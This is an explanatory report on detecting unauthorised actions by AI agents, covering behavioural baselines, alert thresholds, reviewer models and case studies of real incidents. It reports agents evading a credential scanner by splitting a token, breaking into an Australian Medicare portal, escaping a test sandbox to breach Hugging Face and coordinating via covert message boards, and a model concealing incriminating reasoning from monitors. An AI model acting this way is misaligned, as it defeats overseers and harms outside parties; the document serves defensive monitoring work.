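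The method looks back only one step, which an attacker can exploit. If the agent edits the account, looks up a purchase order and then approves the invoice, the approval follows a lookup and appears routine. If half of all supplier edits are followed by a lookup, the score falls from 9.2 to 7.1. The company could condition each probability on the last two steps, but it would then have to estimate about ten times as many probabilities from the same data. The rule `payee_then_payment` doesn't have this weakness, because it stores the change of account until the payment.

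Long sessions also get high scores just because they contain more steps. A morning with 30 usual invoices would score about 9.9, more than the castings invoice on its own. The simplest solution is to score each invoice separately. Averaging over the session is another option, but it can hide one bad invoice among many good ones. Other scores can have the opposite bias. *LogCDM* (2026) shows that a score based on squared deviations from expected frequencies is higher for short sessions, even normal ones, and corrects for length before comparing sessions.

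### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, the company needs scores from invoices that it trusts and did not use to estimate the probabilities. Suppose staff have checked 2,000 of these. If the company is willing to flag 1% of good invoices, it sets the threshold at the score that only 20 of the 2,000 exceed, which might be 6.5. The castings invoice, which scored 9.2, would trigger an alert. If the company handles 40 invoices a day, it would also get about two false alerts per working week.

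Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, set their threshold in the same way, using only successful runs. They also tested what happens when failed runs get into this trusted set by mistake. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When failed runs made up 30% of the trusted set, the AUROC of a detector based on the text of the runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A detector based on the model's internal states was almost unaffected, but a company that buys access to a model usually can't see those states.

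The company may not be able to get exactly the false-positive rate it wants. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a detector with a limited number of possible scores also has a limited number of useful thresholds. If 30 of the 2,000 good invoices took the same rare path, they all have the same score, so any threshold flags all 30 or none.

### When the baseline stops fitting

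An agent's behaviour can change when the vendor updates the model, even if the model's name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that researchers repeated a May 2026 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o in June, with the same settings and version name. A strong effect found in May was absent in June. The researchers infer that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it, though this is only one case. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of Anthropic's models, also found that results from the same version differed from one day to the next.

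*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent after a model update until the team has built and checked a new baseline. That is safe but could take a long time, since the company needed 125 working days to observe ten supplier edits straight after an email. The vendor may release another model before the new baseline is ready. Replaying stored invoices in a test copy of the company's systems is much faster, but it tests the new version only on situations that have already come up.

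The replay also shows what the update changed. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of a fixed set of requests for which two versions produce different outcomes. If 12 of 400 stored invoices have a different outcome, someone can read those 12. Repeating the replay every week would help detect unannounced updates. The measure misses changes within the same type of outcome, such as an approval for the wrong amount, so the company should compare the arguments too.

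A new type of task causes a different problem, because almost everything the agent does looks rare. If the purchasing agent started processing credit notes, its first month could produce many alerts. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) simulated an extreme case by hiding all the tool names a detector had learned. Its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

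The remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each type of task and have people review a new type until there is enough data for its baseline. The scheduling program should assign the type, since a hijacked agent could choose one that makes its actions look normal. But some tasks are too rare for a reliable baseline, and each new baseline adds to the behaviour that counts as normal.

Slow expansion is harder to notice. Many systems use a rolling baseline that gives recent days more weight, so that it keeps up with legitimate change. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) updates each user's average activity $\mu$ from the previous day's count $x$:

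$$\mu_t = \alpha x_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\mu_{t-1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.08$$

If activity grows steadily by $r$ a day, this average settles at $r/\alpha$ below the current level. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 2 supplier edits a day, rising by one every ten days, so $r = 0.1$. The average stays only about 1.25 edits behind. After 200 working days the agent is making 22 edits a day, but with a standard deviation of 2, the z-score never gets much above 0.6.

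To catch this, the company can keep a fixed copy of the baseline from when someone last approved the agent's role, and compare the agent's behaviour with it each month. The comparison will also flag ordinary business growth, so someone has to decide whether the agent should be doing the extra work. Approving a new baseline without that review would permanently hide the expansion.

A group of agents can do something unusual while each agent stays within its own baseline. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which customer-service agents from three departments keep passing the same customer to one another and handle a single problem five times between them.

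Fraud could spread in the same way. Suppose five of a company's 40 purchasing agents write to the same new outside address on one day. One new address is unremarkable for a single agent, so the company has to count across agents to see the pattern. For example, it could count how many agents contacted the same new address, changed suppliers' payment details to the same account, or read the same document before a refusal.

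If each agent has a 1% chance of writing to any new address on a given day, and they behave independently, five or more will do so on about 1 day in 20,000. But agents often change their behaviour at the same time because they share a model, a prompt or a supplier directory. A large supplier that moves to a new email domain could trigger the same alert. Group counts also require the agents' logs to be in one place and to use the same code for each account and address.

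### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if unauthorised actions are rare. Suppose 20 of the larger company's 200,000 daily actions are unauthorised, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 19 actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 199,980, or about 2,000. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 19 out of 2,019, or 0.9%.

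If $\pi$ is the share of items that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Grouping the actions into sessions increases $\pi$. Suppose the 200,000 actions belong to 10,000 sessions, and each of the 20 unauthorised actions is in a different session. At the same rates, the detector correctly flags 19 sessions and wrongly flags about 100, so precision is 16%.

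The improvement depends on keeping the false-positive rate at 1% per session, which is much stricter than 1% per action. With 20 actions in each session, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of actions independently would flag about 18% of good sessions. To stay at 1% per session, it must either wrongly flag only about 0.05% of actions or judge each session as a whole.

The table shows the staffing this requires, assuming a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each action or 20 minutes on each session and reviews alerts for six hours a day.

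| Items judged per day | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 actions | 95% | 1% | 19 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 56 |
| 10,000 sessions | 95% | 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% | 7 |
| 10,000 sessions | 70% | 0.2% | 14 | 20 | 41% | 2 |
| 2,000 high-impact actions | 95% | 1% | 19 | 20 | 49% | 1 |

Few companies would hire 56 people to find 19 unauthorised actions a day. The reviewers would also see about 105 false alerts for every correct one, and might start closing alerts without checking them.

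The third row shows the effect of a stricter threshold, assuming it detects fewer bad sessions. The company would need two reviewers instead of seven but would miss six bad sessions a day instead of one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed sessions could do.

The last row assumes that all 20 unauthorised actions are among the 2,000 high-impact ones. If the company checks only high-impact actions, unauthorised ones are a hundred times more common among those it checks, and one person can handle the alerts. But it would miss preparatory steps that seem minor, such as a change to a supplier's telephone number, unless it classed them as high-impact.

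*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that review capacity, not a target for precision, normally determines the false-positive rate. Two reviewers who can each examine 18 sessions a day can handle 36 alerts. If about 14 of those are correct, the other 22 can be false alerts from the 9,980 good sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. A company that doesn't know how many sessions are bad could start by assuming that all 36 alerts will be false, which gives a rate of 0.36%, and raise the threshold if its reviewers get more alerts than they can handle. To calculate precision, it needs the number of bad sessions, which it can estimate roughly with a random audit.

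### What studies have found

Steve Wilson, chief AI and product officer of the security company Exabeam, argues in Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* that companies should treat AI agents as potential insider threats. Exabeam already sells software that checks employees' and machines' activity against their normal behaviour, and Wilson calls applying the same approach to agents "really promising". He gives no detection or false-positive rates to support this claim about the kind of product his company sells.

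Published studies give rates, though they test very different things. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested baselines of tool use, arguments and timing. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the structure of normal runs, using several patterns of normal behaviour instead of one. The table compares both with the study by Naagarajan and Streif.

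| Study | Data | Baseline | Main result | Artificial anomalies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Recorded office tasks, joined into sessions for 12 invented users | Each user's earlier sessions | At a 5% false-positive rate, caught 24% of events after a takeover, 13% after gradual drift and 7% of hijacked calls | Yes |
| Naagarajan and Streif | 660 customer-service runs with simulated customers | 64 successful runs | AUROC of 0.79 from the model's internal states and 0.55 from text | No, but they were failures, not attacks |
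| *Skynet* | Three public benchmarks | Normal runs from another dataset | High detection with under 1% false positives | Mixture of attacks and agents' own errors |

*Skynet*'s result is by far the best, but it should be treated with caution because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, its normal and abnormal test runs came from different sources. A detector can do well on such a test by recognising the source, which wouldn't help a company whose good and bad sessions come from the same agent.

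Shavit, who is affiliated with the security vendor Silverfort, also tested a check based on a plan. Before each task, a model listed the tools and arguments the task should need, and ordinary software compared each call with the list. This caught 76% of hijacked calls at the same false-positive rate, far more than the baselines did. But it did no better than chance when another person took over the session, because the new person's requests produced new plans that matched the agent's actions. A company worried about stolen logins therefore has a reason to keep a baseline, even a weak one. In sessions of about 20 calls, though, the baseline Shavit built within each session performed close to chance.

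Naagarajan and Streif found that counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, so a complicated detector should have to beat that before a company pays for it. They also calculated how a detector that combined several signals would perform at realistic failure rates. With a false-positive rate of 10%, 25% of the runs it flagged would be actual failures if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for review. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which models coding agents' steps in a way similar to the worked example, reports AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.75 on two sets of runs.

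Many published figures look better than they would in practice because attacks are common in the test data. In 11 detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. In their own tests on synthetic runs, one detector had an AUROC of 0.88. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be correct. At the larger company's rate of 0.2%, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. The researchers trained this detector on labelled attacks, which a company building a baseline usually doesn't have. None of the detectors they trained on the synthetic runs beat chance on AgentDojo.

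Artificial anomalies may also be easier to find than real ones. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) created anomalies by inserting one to three invalid steps into good runs. A nonsensical step probably stands out more than a change of bank details that a supplier appears to have requested. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 31,264 runs of real agents on benchmark tasks and labelled the problems that arose naturally. Of the runs that passed their final test, 9.3% contained a problem, such as an ignored error or a change made before resolving an ambiguity. Models without special training flagged 42–50% of runs, although only 14.8% were labelled anomalous. A model trained on labelled examples caught 81% of the anomalous runs, and about two-thirds of its alerts were correct.

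None of these studies tested an agent that does one narrow task every morning. The purchasing agent should behave more consistently than a general office assistant, so its baseline may work better. The company can test this by planting forged emails in a test copy of its systems and counting how many of the resulting sessions exceed the threshold.

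## Using a second model to review actions

A rule can't detect a purpose that nobody anticipated, and a baseline can show that a session was unusual but not what was wrong with it. Someone has to read the session to find that out. A reviewer model, an AI model that reads another AI system's trace and judges whether its actions were acceptable, can do much of this reading. It can apply a policy written in ordinary language, such as "keep suppliers' prices confidential", to an action that no rule mentions. But it makes mistakes and may judge the same session differently on different days.

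### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer needs the task as the agent received it, the company's written policy and the trace. Developers disagree about how much of the trace to include.

Anthropic gives its reviewer for Claude Code the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results. The agent's messages might contain a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. An attacker's instructions usually enter through tool results. When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

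OpenAI's reviewer for Codex gets more of the trace. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the exact action awaiting approval and a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results, but it doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information, though it rarely does.

If the pump company copied Anthropic's design, its reviewer would not see the castings email. The reviewer would see that the purchasing agent had entered an account ending 7715, but not whether the number came from a supplier or an attacker, or whether the agent had made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out such text protects the reviewer from planted instructions. The pump company can avoid the limitation by giving the reviewer its decision records. A line such as "source of new account number: outside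 email" identifies the origin without including text an attacker may have written. If another vendor runs the reviewer, the company should remove passwords from the trace, as it does from its logs.

Helper agents need extra care because the main agent's instruction appears in a helper's trace where a user's would, so everything the helper does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the instruction when the main agent delegates the work, and the helper's full history when the helper returns the result.

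### What the reviewer returns

A useful review includes a verdict, the event it is based on and what the reviewer couldn't establish. The data company Snowflake has built a detector that returns a decision, supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score in a fixed format. The reviewer should also be able to answer "cannot tell", because if it must choose between "acceptable" and "unauthorised", it will guess when the trace lacks the approver's name.

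The reviewer should identify the event by its call number. Software can then confirm that the call exists, and a person can go straight to it. Staff should test the confidence score before relying on it. If only half of the alerts with a score of 90% are correct, staff should treat a score of 90% as 50%.

Asking a reviewing model for evidence can change its verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, compared reviewers that gave only a verdict with reviewers that also had to quote the text supporting any accusation. For explicit safety violations, requiring a quotation reduced missed cases but sharply increased false alarms. The researchers suggest that the requirement encouraged models to read too much into text that was easy to quote. Requiring a quotation helped little with subtler faults, where the evidence was spread through the session. A company should still ask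 for evidence, because staff can't check an alert quickly without it, but it should measure false alarms with that request included in the reviewer's instructions.

### A review of one session

Suppose that in session 2304, the bearings supplier and the packaging supplier both had invoices on the day's task list. In call 5, the purchasing agent read the bearings supplier's price agreement, and in call 7 it added those prices to the delivery instructions for the packaging supplier's next order. The table shows how a reviewer might judge the session with and without one fact about the business.

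| Part of the review | Without business context | With business context |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Process the overnight invoices" | The same |
| Policy | Keep suppliers' prices confidential | The same |
| Context | None | Suppliers can read their delivery instructions on the company's website |
| Verdict | Probably acceptable | Unauthorised |
| Event | Call 7 | Call 7 |
| Reason | The agent may edit this field and sent nothing outside the company | The edit disclosed one supplier's prices to another |
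| Uncertainty | Who can read the field | Whether the packaging supplier has opened the order |

With the context, someone can remove the prices and check the website's access log. Without it, the session would probably never reach a person.

Context can also help a reviewer dismiss false alarms. For example, a reviewer told whose prices the agreement contained could dismiss the false alarm about the email to the bearings supplier in session 2290.

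Over three weeks, Snowflake ran its detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to test systems by attacking them. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts after taking account of what each test was authorised to cover. Snowflake doesn't report whether any tester went beyond that authorisation, so the trial can't show whether this information made the detector too lenient.

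Reviewers often misjudge consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorised the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A reviewer could similarly accept "process the overnight invoices" as permission to change bank details. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. For payments, the pump company has a simpler option: it can give the reviewer the approval record and instruct it to treat nothing else as approval.

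### When to run it

Reviewing an action before it runs can prevent harm, but it adds delay, and the reviewer sees only the steps so far. Companies usually reserve it for certain actions. OpenAI's Auto-review runs only when Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

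The purchasing agent's ordinary tools would all be inside its boundary, so a reviewer that checked only requests to cross that boundary would never review the castings payment. The company has to list the actions that trigger a review, starting with changes of payee. It also has to decide what happens after a denial. OpenAI tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way, and interrupts it after three consecutive denials or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

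Some problems only become clear over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. In response, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

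After the session, the reviewer model can read the full trace, but any money may already have been spent. Reviewing at this stage suits the many sessions whose effects are small or easy to reverse. The company can also run the reviewer on a random sample of sessions to look for problems that its rules and baselines missed. People should read some of the sampled sessions too, because the model will miss the same kinds of problems there as it does elsewhere.

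### Two-stage review and its cost

In two-stage review, a cheap screen looks at every session and a more capable model reads only those the screen selects. The saving is easy to work out. Suppose the larger company's 10,000 daily sessions average 20,000 tokens each, and the capable model costs $2 per million input tokens. Reading everything would cost

$$10{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times \frac{\$2}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$400\ \text{a day}$$

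If the screen selects 5% of the 10,000 sessions, the capable model reads 500 sessions for $20. A small model at $0.10 per million tokens could screen all 10,000 sessions for another $20. Rules and baseline scores could do the screening for almost nothing, since the company already calculates them.

Reviewing each action before it runs costs more because the reviewer has to reread the session so far each time. The table is based on assumed sessions of 20 actions, each adding 1,000 tokens to the trace.

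| Review | Tokens read by the capable model | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every session, once | 200 million | $400 |
| 5% of sessions, after a small model screens all | 10 million | $40, including the screen |
| Before every action | 2.1 billion | $4,200 |
| Before 2,000 high-impact actions | Up to 40 million | Up to $80 |

These figures exclude the text the reviewer writes. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per session at $10 per million, that adds $200 to the cost of reading every session in full, but only $10 to the two-stage version. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would considerably reduce the cost of repeated reading.

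The saving comes with missed cases, because the capable model never reads what the screen passes over. If the screen selects a share $d_1$ of the bad sessions and the full review catches a share $d_2$ of those, the two stages together catch

$$d = d_1 d_2$$

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 sessions contain an unauthorised action, and the screen and the full review each catch 90% of the unauthorised sessions they examine. The screen selects 18 of the 20, and the full review catches about 16 of those. The screen also selects 482 sessions with no unauthorised action. If the full review wrongly flags 5% of these, staff get about 40 alerts, 16 correct and 24 false, which is slightly more than two people can examine in a day.

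The slower, more careful second stage of a reviewer can miss more than the fast screen before it. Anthropic tested its two-stage reviewer on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The first stage missed 1.8% and the two stages together missed 5.7%, so the second stage dismissed more real attempts than the first overlooked. The same thing happened with the 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic had told the first stage to block when in doubt and relied on the second to remove false alarms. If a company tuned its screen to select very few sessions, the screen would probably miss more than the second stage.

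The sessions that a screen misses also tend to resemble one another. If the purchasing agent often edits delivery instructions, a screen that looks for rare steps will miss the disclosure of prices through such an edit every time. Sending 100 randomly chosen unselected sessions a day to the capable model would cost only $4, but if two of the 9,500 unselected sessions are bad, the sample would include a bad one only about once every 50 days. Planting known bad sessions shows much sooner what the screen misses, but only for the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant.

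### Measured error rates

Most published results come from companies testing their own reviewers. In a partial exception, a two-week project, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the reviewer, but those figures include attacks Apollo had shown Anthropic so that it could fix the weaknesses. On attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

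| Reviewer | Who measured it | Bad cases missed | Good cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's detector | Snowflake | Not reported | 2 of the 3 users flagged, from about 12,000 sessions |
| Claude Code, two stages | Anthropic | 17% of 52 real actions; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls |
| Claude Code, later version | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% of synthetic attacks | Not reported |
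| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, at OpenAI | 9.7% of synthetic actions beyond the user's intent | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| 22 general-purpose models | Yang and colleagues, at universities | From under 10% to about 70% | Varied widely |

Snowflake's 12,000 sessions came from engineering staff who served as a control group. Of the three people its detector flagged, one had an agent that had gone wrong and ended a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that resembled mapping a network. Three other models also reviewed every session, including those the detector had cleared, and people settled the cases where those models disagreed. Snowflake could have used these reviews to estimate how many cases the detector missed, but it hasn't published an estimate. It now runs the detector on about 18,000 of its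 own sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 36 at most. This low flag rate keeps the workload manageable but doesn't show how many cases the detector misses.

The 0.9% for Auto-review counts denials of requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of those denials may have been right, and the figure isn't quite a false-positive rate. OpenAI reports that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections meant to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

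*AutoMonitor-Bench* is the broadest comparison. It has 1,505 pairs, each made up of a good and a bad response to the same task. The bad responses include insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and specification gaming. Across the 22 models, those that missed fewer bad responses tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Choosing a stricter or more lenient model can therefore improve one figure while worsening the other, so a company should ask for both. The benchmark covers answers, code and reasoning rather than business decisions. Half of its responses are bad, so alerts would be correct much less often in ordinary use, where bad responses are rarer. The models tested were also mostly inexpensive, and newer versions have since replaced several of them.

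Training a reviewer on past incidents can make it worse at catching some other problems. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on that problem fell from 59% to zero. But its miss rate for specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all the categories together still left that rate at 70%. If the pump company trained a reviewer only on forged bank details, it should check that the reviewer could still recognise a leaked price list.

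OpenAI gives less detail about how well it monitors its most capable agents. After the incident with the split token, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new monitor caught considerably more bad actions and that all the misses were low-severity, but it gives no rates. In one of those misses, an agent tried, without a good reason, to log in to computing resources belonging to other employees. Many companies would call that a serious unauthorised action even though the attempt failed.

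### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning can reveal a purpose that the actions alone leave unclear. The OpenAI model that split the login token wrote in both its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing so to get round the scanner. An investigator with only the program would have had to infer this.

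Incriminating text in a model's chain of thought is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than its absence is of good behaviour, because a model can do something wrong without writing about it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. Astra's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

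OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its written reasoning, if the monitor relied partly on that reasoning.

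Reviewing a model's reasoning may become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more processing before it writes anything. They worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

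A company should therefore use an agent's written reasoning to find sessions worth investigating, never to rule out a problem in one. The purchasing agent wrote that it changed the castings supplier's account because the supplier had sent new bank details, but this only repeated the claim in the email.

A reviewer's dependence on the agent's reasoning matters most when the company changes the agent's model, because the update could make the reviewer miss more even if the reviewer itself stays the same. The company can test for this by having the reviewer check the same set of known bad sessions with and without the reasoning. If it catches far fewer without the reasoning, the company should add evidence from tool calls and target systems before the next update. Many customers will have to rely on that evidence from the start, because vendors often withhold the reasoning.

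### Is it practical for AI to police AI?

Steve Wilson of Exabeam told Computer Weekly in 2025 that using AI to monitor another AI could double the cost of a system, because checking each prompt may take as much computation as answering it. He also warned of a delay of several seconds per prompt. Wilson accepts that AI is part of the solution, but he prefers baselines.

His estimate is about right if a reviewer of the same price reads the session so far before every action, because it then processes roughly as much text as the agent does. Under the assumptions in the cost table, that is 210,000 tokens per session, while reading the finished session once takes 20,000. The purchasing agent uses £3–£5 of model time each morning. Even if its trace ran to 200,000 tokens, reading it all once at $2 per million would cost about $0.40, plus the cost of the verdict.

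In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. Ordinary customers usually can't see a model's internal activity, so their computing overhead may differ.

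The delay that review adds is harder to assess. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI tracks it but give no figure, and ShieldAgent took more than 30 seconds per run. Both OpenAI and Anthropic limit delays by letting routine actions go ahead without review. A few seconds before a payment would hardly matter to the pump company, because the alternative is to wait for the finance manager to arrive at nine.

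People don't review well at this volume, which is the stronger practical argument for reviewer models. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the reviewer model blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the model would have allowed. The model's block rate also stayed the same in long sessions. But most of the testers approved requests without paying much attention, and Anthropic says that replacing careful human review with its reviewer is arguably a step backwards. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. At the pump company, a model could read every session, but a person should still phone the supplier before the agent changes a bank account.

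## How real cases were noticed and contained

A reviewer model can flag only the sessions it receives. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI held records of the session for almost two months before its staff found the break-in. Incidents like this show how long detection takes and whether a missing record or a human decision delayed it.

### The Medicare portal

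IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of the incident. The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. It was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

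Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
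| 11 September, 2:12pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 92 |

Most accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the delay between the break-in and OpenAI's email at 84 days. That figure counts from 18 June, the date of the break-in in American time, to the date of the email in Australian time. The delay was 83 days if both dates are given in the same country's time.

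Detection took up to 54 of those days and notification at least 29. No alert led OpenAI to the case. It found the activity while searching older training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. That is plausible, because the agent was repeatedly blocked and worked around the blocks, a pattern that a refusal-then-retry rule is designed to detect. The agency's own logs also contained evidence, which its staff later used to check OpenAI's account. A routine comparison of the server's files with a clean copy might also have revealed the files the agent wrote.

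Monitoring did not cause the 29-day delay. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it emailed the agency, but it used an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox, which attracted hoaxes, once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered to provide evidence. Staff then spent several more days confirming the weakness before they took the portal offline.

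The email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the agent accessing them, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. An early notification will often contain mistakes, so the sender should say what it hasn't checked yet and correct any errors as it learns more.

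OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The week before, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

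### The warnings before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case is more troubling for anyone who builds monitoring, because the alerts worked and the intrusion still happened. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke out of that environment to look for material that would help them pass the tests, and compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

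OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before that. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents on a server meant only to supply software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the security tests and the improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on-call staff decided the tests didn't need to stop.

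The agents' activity overloaded the package server, which failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. The tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

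Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. On 20 July, the two companies realised they had probably been investigating the same incident.

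Responders knew about the message board and the scanning on 27 June, but OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board's existence and significance. Another network log would not have helped much. A shared case register, which records human decisions and takes almost no effort to keep, would have put the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage on one page, together with the reasons for letting the tests continue.

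OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate about its own product after it knew what to look for. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and without payment, but it didn't check this claim because OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside its scope.

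### Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

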